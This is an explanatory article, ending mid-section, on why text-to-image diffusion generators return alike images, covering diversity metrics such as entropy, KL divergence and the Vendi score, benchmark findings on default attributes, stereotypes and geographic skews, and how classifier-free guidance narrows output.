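# Lack of diversity in text-to-image generators, and letting users set the distribution of attributes

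## Image sets, attributes and ways to measure diversity

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image. Platforms built on these models usually return several images per request, and *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number as four to eight. The images returned for one request form an image set, and they often look alike. When Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, gave a generator the prompt "a picture of a car", it kept returning similar car models in similar colours and landscapes. Researchers have since worked on measuring this sameness, tracing its causes, and building tools that let users say what should vary before the generator runs again.

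If nearly every doctor in a set of images has the same sex, age and skin colour, the set repeats a stereotype. Michelessa and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such skews by gender, geographic origin and social background. A lack of diversity also makes a set less useful to people looking for ideas. One person the researchers interviewed often went through twenty or more images before choosing one for a presentation slide, and near-copies would have been little help.

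### From noise to a picture

Many text-to-image generators are diffusion models. Engineers train one by mixing random noise into real pictures and adjusting a neural network until it predicts well which part of the mixture is noise. To generate a picture, the trained network starts from noise and removes it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the version that underlies the widely used Stable Diffusion models.

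1. The software draws a grid of random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. This is the starting noise. The grid is smaller than the final picture: with a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64.
2. A text encoder, itself a neural network, converts the prompt into lists of numbers.
3. The main network takes in the noisy grid, the current step and the encoded prompt, and estimates the noise in the grid. The prompt enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that weights each part of the text by its relevance to each part of the grid.
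4. The software removes some of the estimated noise and goes back to step 3, often dozens of times.
5. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full picture.

Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy grid at step t, τ(y) the encoded prompt, and ε_θ the network's estimate of the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as refinement from coarse to fine, in which the broad layout settles before the detail.

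The starting noise therefore strongly affects the picture. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) explains that to get five different pictures of tulips, one draws five separate samples of noise and runs the same prompt on each. A number called the seed fixes the noise, so anyone who reuses the seed with the same prompt and settings gets the same picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) examined about 46 million images from two generators, using 1,024 seeds on each of some 22,500 prompts. Given only an image, a classifier identified which of the 1,024 seeds had produced it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Some seeds tended to give greyscale pictures whatever the prompt. With the same seed, a horse stayed in nearly the same place in the frame when only the adjective in front of it changed. In a smaller test, switching seeds partway through generation made no visible difference,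 which suggests that the noise at the very start has most of the effect, though that test used only two seeds and one sampling method. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that the initial noise strongly influences colour palette and pose.

By default, each image is generated from the same prompt with fresh noise. This is called independent sampling, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") sampling in papers. Independently sampled images can still be similar. If a generator makes a car red nine times in ten, ten independent images will all show red cars about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), even when the sampling works correctly. The noise determines which image is drawn from the distribution, but the model and the prompt determine the distribution itself, which can be very narrow.

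Diversity is a property of a set of images, so a single image of a red car is neither diverse nor undiverse. Low diversity is a fault in the generator only when it concerns attributes that the prompt left open. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of the prompt with two requests to the generator DALL-E 3. One asked for a matte orange ball in the centre of a pure white background, and the other for an orange ball against white. On the paper's scale of similarity within a set, where 1 is the maximum, the images scored 0.99 for the detailed prompt and 0.68 for the loose one, which doesn't specify where the ball goes or whether "orange" means the fruit or the colour.

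### Attributes, labels and shares

Suppose a generator returns ten images for "a picture of a car": six red cars, two blue, one green, one yellow and none purple. Colour is an attribute, a way in which images can differ, and red is a label, one value of that attribute. The attribute distribution is the share of the set that carries each label, which here is 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0 per cent. The target distribution is the set of shares that a user or provider wants. Distribution steering means changing how images are generated so that the set moves towards that target.

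Naming the attribute changes how people judge diversity. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people two image sets side by side and asked which was more diverse. The sets varied in the attribute being studied, the subject of the pictures, or both. When the question did not name the attribute, people gave the intended answer in 30.0 per cent of comparisons between sets of four images and 26.7 per cent between sets of eight. Naming it raised the figures to 82.5 and 53.3 per cent. For the sets of eight, asking people to count the different versions before comparing raised the figure further, to 77.9 per cent. The trial covered only ten combinations of subject and attribute, and the researchers' own definition decided which answer was right. The low scores therefore show that people look for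 variety in different places when no attribute is named, not that they are bad at seeing it. Users also differ in the variety they want. When participants in a study by Khanuja and colleagues saw the same set of images of people at a table with laptops and books, they asked for changes in the laptops, in what the people were doing, or in their ethnicity.

Even once the attribute is chosen, "more diverse" can mean three things. A user may want coverage, where every label on the list appears at least once. The ten cars lack only purple, so replacing one red car with a purple one would achieve this. Or the user may want equal shares, which would require two cars of each colour and therefore more than that one swap. Or the user may want the set to match a chosen target, which can be as uneven as they like. If the target is 50 per cent red, 20 per cent blue and 10 per cent for each of the other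 colours, the set after the swap (five, two, one, one, one) matches it exactly, while a set with equal shares does not.

All three aims appear in practice. Albuquerque and colleagues call a set perfectly diverse if every value of every relevant attribute appears in at least one image, which is coverage. They add that no realistic set can achieve this for all attributes, because the combinations multiply. Five colours, five settings and four camera angles, for example, make a hundred kinds of picture. They therefore pick a few attributes that matter. Six of the eight people whom Michelessa and colleagues interviewed also judged diversity by how many labels a set covered, but one of them, looking for pictures of a manhole, wanted it in the centre of most images and in a corner of just a few. Ecologists have long had a similar disagreement. *VendiRL* (2025), a paper on training software agents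 to acquire varied skills, recounts that some accounts of biological diversity stress abundance and others balance. Equal shares are therefore one choice among several, even when a tool assumes them without telling the user.

### CLIP and embeddings

Counting labels by hand is slow, so most of the work described here automates it, very often with CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained this model on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as the coordinates of a point. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and pushes the embeddings of the N true pairs together and those of the N² − N false pairs apart. After training, the embedding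 of a photograph of a red car lies near the embedding of the words "a red car".

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how near two embeddings are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To label an image by colour, the software compares it with the text for each label and picks the label with the highest score. An image that scored 0.27 with "red car" and 0.22 with "blue car" would be labelled red. Comparing an image with the full prompt gives a rough measure of prompt alignment, which is how well the image matches the prompt.

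Labelling of this kind makes errors that don't show in a histogram. If the list has no orange, an orange car will be counted as red or yellow, because each image gets the highest-scoring label even if none fits. CLIP also scores the whole picture, so the background can determine the label. One participant used Varif.ai, the tool that Michelessa and colleagues built, to make colourful frogs. The tool kept counting them as green when most were not, and the participant suspected that the grass was the cause.

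### Label counts and entropy

The simplest measure is the count itself. The car set covers four of five colours. Coverage ignores how the images divide among those colours, however, and a set with seven red cars and one each of blue, green and yellow would score the same. Shannon entropy takes the division into account:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of each label, ln is the natural logarithm, and a label with no images adds nothing. For the cars, H = 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.09 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten red cars would give 0, and two of each colour would give ln 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five labels. Raising e to the power H gives a number that is easier to interpret: e^1.09 is 2.97, so the ten cars are about as varied as a set divided equally among three colours. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, trace this "effective number" to ecology,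 where it is used to count species.

Entropy depends only on the proportions of the labels, so six purple cars, two yellow, one red and one blue would also score 1.09, whatever the user had asked for. It treats red and orange as just as different as red and blue, and any mistakes in the labels carry over into the score. Images with different labels can also look alike. In the trial by Albuquerque and colleagues, people shown a supposedly diverse set of eight chairs counted only three or four types, because materials such as iron and aluminium looked much the same in the pictures.

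### Distance from a target

When there is a target, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the measured shares and q for the target shares, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree. Against equal shares of 20 per cent, red contributes 0.6 × ln 3 = 0.659, blue contributes nothing because its share is already right, and green and yellow contribute 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069 each. Purple adds nothing, since its measured share is zero. The total is 0.52 nats. Michelessa and colleagues report an inverse of this divergence, so that higher is better, under the name diversity alignment. A plainer term for the same idea is distribution match.

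The table applies the measures described so far to four sets of ten cars. The last column uses the earlier uneven target of 50 per cent red, 20 per cent blue and 10 per cent for each other colour.

| Red, blue, green, yellow, purple | Colours covered | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Divergence from equal shares | Divergence from uneven target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
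| 6, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1.09 | 2.97 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 3.89 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 1.61 | 5 | 0 | 0.23 |

The original set, with a colour missing, is closer to the uneven target than the perfectly even set is.

The order of p and q matters. If they are swapped, the divergence of the cars from equal shares becomes Σ q ln(q / p), and the purple term, 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0), is infinite. A set that lacks one colour then scores as badly as a set that lacks four. Lai and colleagues point out that this is useful in training, where the real data take the place of the target, because the unbounded penalty for giving zero probability to something in the data pushes a model to cover everything. It is unhelpful for a set of ten pictures. Adding a small amount to every count avoids the zero, but the result then depends heavily on the amount. Adding 1 to each colour gives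 0.21 nats, and adding 0.1 gives 0.65. The first order can also give infinity, if a user sets purple to zero and one purple car turns up.

The result also depends on the list of labels. Adding orange to the list, when none of the cars is orange, raises the divergence from equal shares from 0.52 to 0.70, although no picture has changed. Small sets are also noisy. A generator that made each of the five colours with a probability of one fifth would still omit at least one colour from a set of ten pictures about 48 per cent of the time, so a single set of ten with no purple car is weak evidence that the generator is biased.

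### Span

The remaining two measures use similarities between images, commonly between their embeddings, instead of labels. Span measures how far the embeddings spread from their average. Michelessa and colleagues define it as the 95th percentile of ‖z − z̄‖, where z is the embedding of an image and z̄ is the mean of all the embeddings. This is roughly the radius of the cloud of embeddings, leaving out the most distant 5%. They took the measure from *Directed Diversity* (2021), a study of how to get varied ideas from crowds of people, which used the 90th percentile to keep outliers from dominating.

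Span measures how far images lie from their mean, but it doesn't detect repeated images. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and ten images are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre, each image is at distance 1 from it, and the span is 1. If the set instead has five copies of one image at the left edge of the circle and five copies of another at the right edge, the mean and span are unchanged, even though the set contains only two distinct images.

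Because span uses a percentile, a few more distant images can also raise it sharply. If 97 of a hundred images coincide and the other three lie 10 units away, the mean shifts by 0.3 and the span is 0.3. With six distant images, the span is 9.4. A high span also doesn't show what varied, since a change of background can move an embedding as far as a change of car. *Directed Diversity* applied six measures to five toy arrangements of points, and span and entropy ranked the arrangements differently. One arrangement had a span of 0.370 and an entropy of 1.386, while another had a smaller span of 0.327 but a larger entropy of 1.733.

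### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to carry the ecologists' effective number over to cases without labels. It starts from a similarity between every two images, with 1 for identical and 0 for entirely different. These numbers fill a square table K with n rows for n images. One divides K by n, computes its eigenvalues λ (numbers that describe how the total divides among independent directions of variation, and which here add up to 1), and takes

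Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If four images form two pairs of identical images, with nothing in common between the pairs, the eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2, meaning the set effectively contains two different images. Four entirely different images would score 4, and four copies of one image would score 1. If similarity is 1 for cars of the same colour and 0 otherwise, the ten cars score 2.97, the same as the effective number calculated from their label counts.

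The score's extra complexity is useful when images are partly alike. Suppose that two of the four images show a red car in a city, the other two show a blue car in the countryside, and each shared attribute adds 0.5 to the similarity between two images. The score is 2. If the set instead contains one image of each combination (red in the city, red in the countryside, blue in the city, blue in the countryside), the score rises to 2.83. Separate histograms for colour and setting would be identical for both sets, with two images in each category.

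Friedman and Dieng found a similar gap in real output. They compared two older generators trained on pictures of three digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. Both generators produced all 1,000, and the effective numbers from the label counts were also close, at 921 and 949. The Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the training data. These scores used similarities based on a classifier's probabilities, so digits that were hard to read would also have lowered them. Repetition may therefore not explain the whole gap.

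Friedman and Dieng note that random noise scores well, and they advise pairing the score with a measure of image quality. They also stress that the choice of similarity function matters, because an overly sensitive one makes every set look diverse and an insensitive one makes no set look diverse. General-purpose embeddings mix all attributes together, so Khanuja and colleagues compute the score from embeddings tied to a named attribute. They then rescale it as (score − 1) / (n − 1), so that it runs from 0 to 1 for sets of any size. The set of two identical pairs gets one third.

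Part of the choice between coverage and balance is also built into the formula. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score to a family with an adjustable parameter called the order. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and high orders to duplicates. If similarity is based only on colour, the ten cars score close to 4 at the lowest orders, 2.97 at order 1 (the standard score) and 1.67 at infinite order, where the score depends only on the share of cars that are red (six in ten).

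To check the Vendi score against human judgement, Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 ratings of image sets from five generators and measured how often the score matched the raters' choice of the more diverse set. With the best embeddings they tried, it matched about 65 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent when the two generators differed more. The score can therefore separate a clearly narrow generator from a clearly varied one, but it is not accurate enough to decide between two image sets of similar diversity.

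## What generators draw when the prompt leaves an attribute open

The prompt "a refrigerator in a kitchen" leaves the colour open, so the generator fills it in. How much the colour varies across the images is the generator's default diversity for that attribute. Any tool that steers the generator through text depends on a separate ability, which is to produce a red refrigerator when the prompt asks for one. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures both, using the Does-It Metric (DIM) for default diversity and the Can-It Metric (CIM) for the ability to produce an attribute on request.

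### How DIMCIM builds its prompts

The researchers chose 30 kinds of object, such as birds, tables and refrigerators, from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They used 31 captions for each kind and left out captions about people. The language model Llama 3.1 then listed visual attributes that each object could plausibly have, with labels for each attribute, such as wood, plastic and metal for a table's material. The researchers checked the lists by hand and removed labels that overlap or that a picture can't show clearly.

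Llama next removed the object's visual details from each caption but kept the scene. "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room", which the paper calls a coarse prompt. To make a dense prompt, Llama added a single label, such as metal, skipping labels that would make the sentence odd. This gave 930 coarse prompts and 14,641 dense ones, covering 494 labels. Each generator made 30 images per dense prompt, about 439,000 in total, and the same number from the coarse prompts.

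### How the two scores work

A separate vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, then looks for the labels. For each image and each material on the list it answers a question such as "Does this figure show a metal dining table?", and the probability it gives to "yes" is the image's score for that label. The researchers left the living room out of the question because the background had been influencing the scores. For each label they then computed

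S = (average score of the label) − (average score of the other labels of the same attribute)

Suppose the list has four colours, and the refrigerators a generator draws average 0.9 for white and 0.1 each for black, red and blue. S is then 0.8 for white and −0.27 for each of the others. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S, or 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If all four colours had the same average, every S would be 0 and the score would be 1.

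The Can-It score uses the dense prompts. For images made from a prompt that names red, the researchers compute S for red. They then average the results over all requests. If the images average 0.85 for red and 0.10 for the other colours, the request contributes 0.75. A negative number means the other labels appeared more strongly than the requested one.

The Does-It score can be high for a very narrow set of images. If the list has ten materials and every bag is leather, a perfect scorer gives S = 1 for leather and −1/9 for each of the other nine. The average absolute value is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. With a list of two materials, the same collapse would score 0. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection with the example of all-leather bags, which score 0.8 on DIMCIM's scale and 0.18 on its own. DIMCIM's lists average about 3.4 labels per attribute, so complete collapse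 on every attribute would still score about 0.41. The scores are therefore useful for comparing generators, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that the images are 80 per cent diverse.

### Results for four generators

Teotia and colleagues tested two generations of latent diffusion model (LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L), the proprietary model Flow-Int, and FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs.

| Generator | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
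|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the larger generators follow requests better but vary less when the prompt leaves an attribute open. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the Does-It scores differ by only 0.03, the largest generator does not have the highest Can-It score, and the four generators also differ in design and training data.

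A second test changed only the generator's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Raising the scale from 2 to 7.5 on Flow-Int lowered its Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised its Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315. This is better evidence of a trade-off because nothing else changed. Raising the scale also changed the Does-It score more than switching from the smallest generator to the largest did.

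### Why the refrigerator can be steered

LDM2.1 scored low for variety in refrigerator colour when the prompt left colour open, even though it reliably produced a colour when the prompt named one. The model could therefore generate other colours, but was unlikely to do so when the prompt didn't specify them.

Steering through text relies on this gap. Suppose one refrigerator in fifty comes out red by default, but nine in ten do when the prompt includes "red". Ten independent images from the coarse prompt would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including a red refrigerator, compared with 90 per cent for a single image from the "red" prompt. A tool can therefore leave the generator unchanged and divide the image set among several prompts, such as four images for white, three for red and three for blue. If the generator could not produce a red refrigerator, rewording the prompt would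 not help, and someone would have to retrain the generator or intervene in some other way.

By default, the generators drew mostly passenger aircraft, wooden tables and perched birds, although LDM3.5L produced military aircraft, glass tables and flying birds on request. Most of the generators also handled colours, materials, patterns and dog breeds well when the prompt named them.

Other requests failed. All four generators kept drawing pillows and blankets on beds described as having none, and wheels on suitcases described as "without wheels". None could reliably draw an upside-down bowl. FLUX.1-dev, the largest, was bad at drawing broken umbrellas and boats on land, which smaller generators drew better.

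Generators drew some attribute values by default but often failed to draw them when the prompt asked for them. Flow-Int drew full refrigerators for coarse prompts but rarely when the prompt asked for a full one, and LDM3.5L did the same with birds with closed wings. A tool that lets users set attributes may therefore work well for a refrigerator's colour but fail for how full it is.

### How often one label dominates

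DIMCIM's averages don't show how lopsided a typical attribute is, but *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) counted labels directly. It covered 100 everyday things with about four attributes each, for a total of 405 pairs. Three prompts put each thing somewhere usual, and three put it somewhere odd, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. Twelve generators made 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about pictures, then picked a label for each image. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.2 per cent of 1,000 images.

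The GRADE score is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. The table lists five of the twelve generators. The last column shows how many of the 405 pairs had the same label in at least 80 per cent of their images. The paper calls this a default behaviour.

| Generator | Score, six prompts pooled | Score, one prompt at a time | Pairs with a default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
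| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 40% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 56% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 | 56% |

The middle column is closer to what a user sees, because a user normally sends one prompt and gets several images. The pooled score is higher because changing the scene can change the label. Measured one prompt at a time, FLUX.1-dev had a default behaviour in 70 per cent of cases.

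For most of the generators, the scores of individual attributes cluster near the two ends of the scale, which the averages don't show. An attribute tends to be either well varied or almost fixed. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.99 for where it put neon signs in a retro diner and 0 for whether rugs in a palace had a pattern (they always did). SDXL made 99.6 per cent of its detectives male, and every clock from FLUX.1-schnell was analogue. Some of these defaults are reasonable. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew 97.4 per cent of its bricks in stacks, which is how people usually see them, but the entropy score is still highest for an even split.

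Across the twelve generators, larger ones tended to produce less diverse images (a correlation of −0.7 between size and diversity). Rassin and colleagues do not conclude that size is the cause, because the generators also differ in data and architecture. They also found that the more varied generators produced more images that fitted no label, and about 80 per cent of the such images they checked lacked the requested object. Some of the older generators' variety may therefore have come with worse prompt alignment.

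### The link to training images

People rarely write "yellow banana" in a caption, because readers expect bananas to be yellow. When a training caption says only "banana", the banana in the image is therefore usually yellow, and Rassin and colleagues argue that this is a main source of generators' default behaviour. They tested the idea on three older Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. For 50 pairs of thing and attribute, they found LAION captions that mentioned the thing but not the attribute, then compared the attribute's labels in the matching photographs with those in images generated from the same captions.

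The label shares in the generated images and the photographs correlated at 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the model. The diversity scores were also close, at 0.62 to 0.68 for the generated images and 0.64 to 0.65 for the photographs. With prompts from outside LAION, the correlations fell to between 0.61 and 0.72.

Teotia and colleagues found much the same with a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, another public collection. They ran the Does-It scoring on the training images and the generated ones, label by label, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85. Ceramic bowls, for example, scored high in both and wooden bowls low. Statistically, the training images therefore account for roughly 72 per cent (0.85 squared) of the variation in the generator's defaults. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the same vision-language model scored both sets. If it tends to label any bowl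 as ceramic, both scores for that label will be too high.

One exception was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but which the generator hardly ever drew from coarse prompts. Teotia and colleagues conclude that adding more pictures of a neglected label may not be enough to make it appear by default. The prompts might partly explain this, since each one keeps the scene of its COCO caption, and a scene with a branch or a feeder suggests a perched bird.

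Training images also don't explain why some generators produce less varied images than others. The three models that Rassin and colleagues could check produced images about as varied as their training data, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev scored well below those three on the full test.

### What human raters found

In GRADE and DIMCIM, software assigns or scores the labels, so human judgement is a useful check. Albuquerque and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked raters to count the versions of a named attribute, such as the colour of an apple, and then compare two sets of eight images or call them equal. This template had worked best in their trial. In the main study, 20 raters compared five generators on 86 object-attribute pairs, drawn from food and drink, nature, and human-made objects. Five raters judged each comparison, and their agreement was high.

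For each pair of generators, the researchers took the most common verdict on each object and counted how many objects each generator won. A binomial test then gave the probability of a split at least that uneven if both were equally likely to win any object. With 86 objects and no ties, a generator needs 53 wins for a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. Margins don't affect the test, so a set with one extra colour counts as much as a set with seven extra.

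Flux 1.1 and Google's Imagen 3 did best, as neither lost significantly to any other generator. The order of the other three is unclear because the main text and an appendix table conflict. In the main text, DALL-E 3 beat Imagen 2.5, and Muse 2.2 beat no other generator. In the table, DALL-E 3 is level with Imagen 2.5 and behind Muse 2.2. According to the abstract, the paper identifies the categories where generators do worst, but it contains no such breakdown.

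The Vendi score agreed only modestly with these raters, and specifying the relevant attribute to the embedding model did not improve the agreement. With embeddings that combine an image and a text, asking about the object's attribute gave no consistent improvement over asking "Where is the Eiffel Tower?". The score was also close to chance at identifying sets that people had judged equal. The researchers got better results with a newer approach, in which they showed the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash both sets at once and instructed it to count the versions. The model was more accurate than the human raters on the small trial set with known answers.

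Newer generators did well here, whereas GRADE found less variety in newer ones. But the two studies tested different generators. Albuquerque and colleagues included no early Stable Diffusion model, and their Flux 1.1 is a different release from FLUX.1-dev. Their raters also counted versions, which is close to measuring coverage, whereas GRADE uses entropy. The two results are compatible if newer generators can produce many versions but produce the same one most of the time, though neither study tested this.

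Recent generators can still be very repetitive. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports Vendi scores for 50 COCO captions with ten images each, so the highest possible score is 10. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged between 2.2 and 2.4, and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 between 3.2 and 3.8. Khanuja and colleagues built their tool to correct this kind of repetition. But COCO captions already specify many details, so some of the similarity comes from the prompts.

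### Colour, pose, style and setting

The best evidence is on colour, and it shows that variety depends on the object as well as the attribute. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.78 on the GRADE scale for the colour of cars in a dealership, but the bottles it drew in a desert were almost all orange.

Colour defaults can also change when a company replaces a generator with a faster version. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 such pairs on 48 objects. For each attribute they measured the total variation distance, which is the share of images that would need a different label for the two distributions to agree, and subtracted the amount expected by chance. For colour the result ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Some fast versions drew fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while a fast version of FLUX did the reverse. In the five fast versions where the researchers tried naming the colour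 in the prompt, doing so removed 74 to 90 per cent of the difference, which is further evidence that text strongly influences colour.

The evidence on pose consists of examples, without an average. In DIMCIM, generators mostly drew perched birds by default. They could draw flying birds on request, but often not birds with closed wings. In tests by Yin and colleagues, results for camera angle differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 between the fast and slow versions, but both could produce an equally narrow range of angles. Basu and colleagues found a reasonable range of angles in generated pictures of cars, while most cars in the real photographs they used for comparison appeared from the side.

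The evidence is weakest for style. The prompts in DIMCIM and in the DeepMind study include the style of objects such as hats and chairs, but neither paper gives a separate result for it. Style is also hard to judge. In the DeepMind trial, the human raters and the Gemini models gave similar answers on almost everything except the style of buildings.

Basu and colleagues measured how much objects and their backgrounds varied in 160,000 pictures from four generators. The pictures showed ten kinds of object in 16 countries, from prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". A vision-language model answered questions about each object, such as whether the roof was flat or sloped, and about its background, such as whether the road was paved. For each question, they calculated the effective number of answers and rescaled it from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more variety. The average score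 was 0.31 for backgrounds and 0.44 for objects. Most backgrounds were quiet and empty, and only 3.4 per cent of the pictures contained water.

Backgrounds varied less than objects both in the generated pictures and in GeoDE, a collection of real photographs from many countries, where backgrounds scored 0.42 and objects 0.60. The generated pictures reached about 74 per cent of the real figure for backgrounds and 73 per cent for objects, so the shortfall does not seem to be specific to backgrounds. The comparison is rough, because the photographs included none from India or the United States.

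### People and places

Much of the early work on defaults concerned people. Audits such as *Stable Bias* (2023) gave generators template prompts, "a photo of a" followed by an occupation, and found that the people who appeared often followed social stereotypes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the templates with scenes and also tested whether a request could overcome the default.

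They started from published lists of stereotypes and wrote three prompts for each scene. One left the attribute open, one added the stereotyped label, and one added its opposite. From 4,705 such trios they kept the 1,831 in which the generator Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype when given the open prompt. In those scenes, it drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of images and the opposite in 5 per cent. Because of the selection, these figures don't show how common stereotyped defaults are overall. Before the selection, Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in about a third of the trios.

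Three other generators showed similar defaults in the same scenes. GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype rating of the four, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, even though 99.6 per cent of its images matched the prompt. A generator can evidently follow prompts and still produce stereotypes where they leave an attribute open.

Naming an attribute in the prompt does not always override the stereotype. In cases where all three images Qwen-Image drew from a prompt that left the attribute open showed the stereotype, naming the stereotyped label worked 97 per cent of the time, but naming the opposite label worked only 54 per cent of the time. When the prompt named the opposite label, 31 per cent of the images still showed the stereotype. For the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation", every image that Dai and colleagues sampled showed a man.

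Suppose a tool is meant to produce an even split in such a scene and sends five prompts for each label. On average, about 6.4 of the ten images will show the stereotype, 2.7 the opposite and 0.9 neither. This is more balanced than the default, but the tool would have to check the images and generate more to reach an even split. The gap appeared in Stable Diffusion 3 as well as Qwen-Image.

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) studied how well generated pictures represent different countries. GeoDiv, led by the same first author, measures how much the pictures vary once the prompt names a country. In its tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 99 per cent of Egyptian houses in stone and 88 per cent of British ones in brick. Across the four generators, 77 per cent of cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel, while 85 per cent of those in the United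 States were on paved roads. On a scale of visible wealth from 1 to 5, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, and those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain averaged 3.53. FLUX.1-dev's pictures looked wealthier almost everywhere because it tended to draw the same kind of smart suburban house whatever the country.

Basu and colleagues also tried a simple correction for houses in India. They wrote prompts that named different levels of wealth and generated more images for the levels that were rare by default. Annotators from India labelled both the old and new sets. On the scale from 0 to 1, diversity of wealth rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1-dev. The researchers knew which levels to ask for because they had first measured the default shares. A user with only a handful of images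 would not have that information.

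## Why the images come out alike, and automatic fixes

Images come out alike partly because of the training pictures and partly because developers narrow the output further in later steps. They strengthen the prompt's influence during generation, compress slow generators into fast ones, and train generators on scores that predict which images people will like. Researchers have built automatic fixes that make the images more varied without asking the user anything.

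### Classifier-free guidance

Without extra help, diffusion models tend to produce incoherent pictures that match the prompt poorly, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, point out. Almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models therefore use classifier-free guidance, a method introduced by Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the software sometimes replaces the prompt with a blank, so that one network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation it then runs the network both ways and combines the two estimates:

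ε̃ = ε(z) + γ × (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the noisy grid, c is the encoded prompt, ε(z) is the estimate without the prompt, ε(z, c) is the estimate with it, and γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1, the formula gives ε(z, c). Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

In terms of probability, guidance aims at each noise level for a distribution proportional to

p(x) × p(c | x)^γ

where p(x) is how common an image x is when there is no prompt, and p(c | x) is how well the caption c fits it. Suppose red and blue cars are equally common, and their fit to the caption stands at 3 to 2. At γ = 1 the generator would draw 60 per cent red cars and 40 per cent blue. At γ = 4 the ratio becomes 3⁴ to 2⁴, or 81 to 16, which is about 84 per cent red and 16 per cent blue. At γ = 7.5 it is about 95 to 5. The chance that a set of four shows only red cars rises from 13 per cent at γ = 1 to 49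 per cent at γ = 4.

Real guided sampling only approximates this formula. Bradley and Nakkiran exactly solved a simple case in which each "image" is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 before guidance. At γ = 4, the formula gives a variance of 0.4. Their equations for two standard samplers give 0.28 for DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and 0.13 for DDIM, which does not. Both samplers therefore narrow the output more than the formula does in this case. In a second example, guidance also shifted the distribution.

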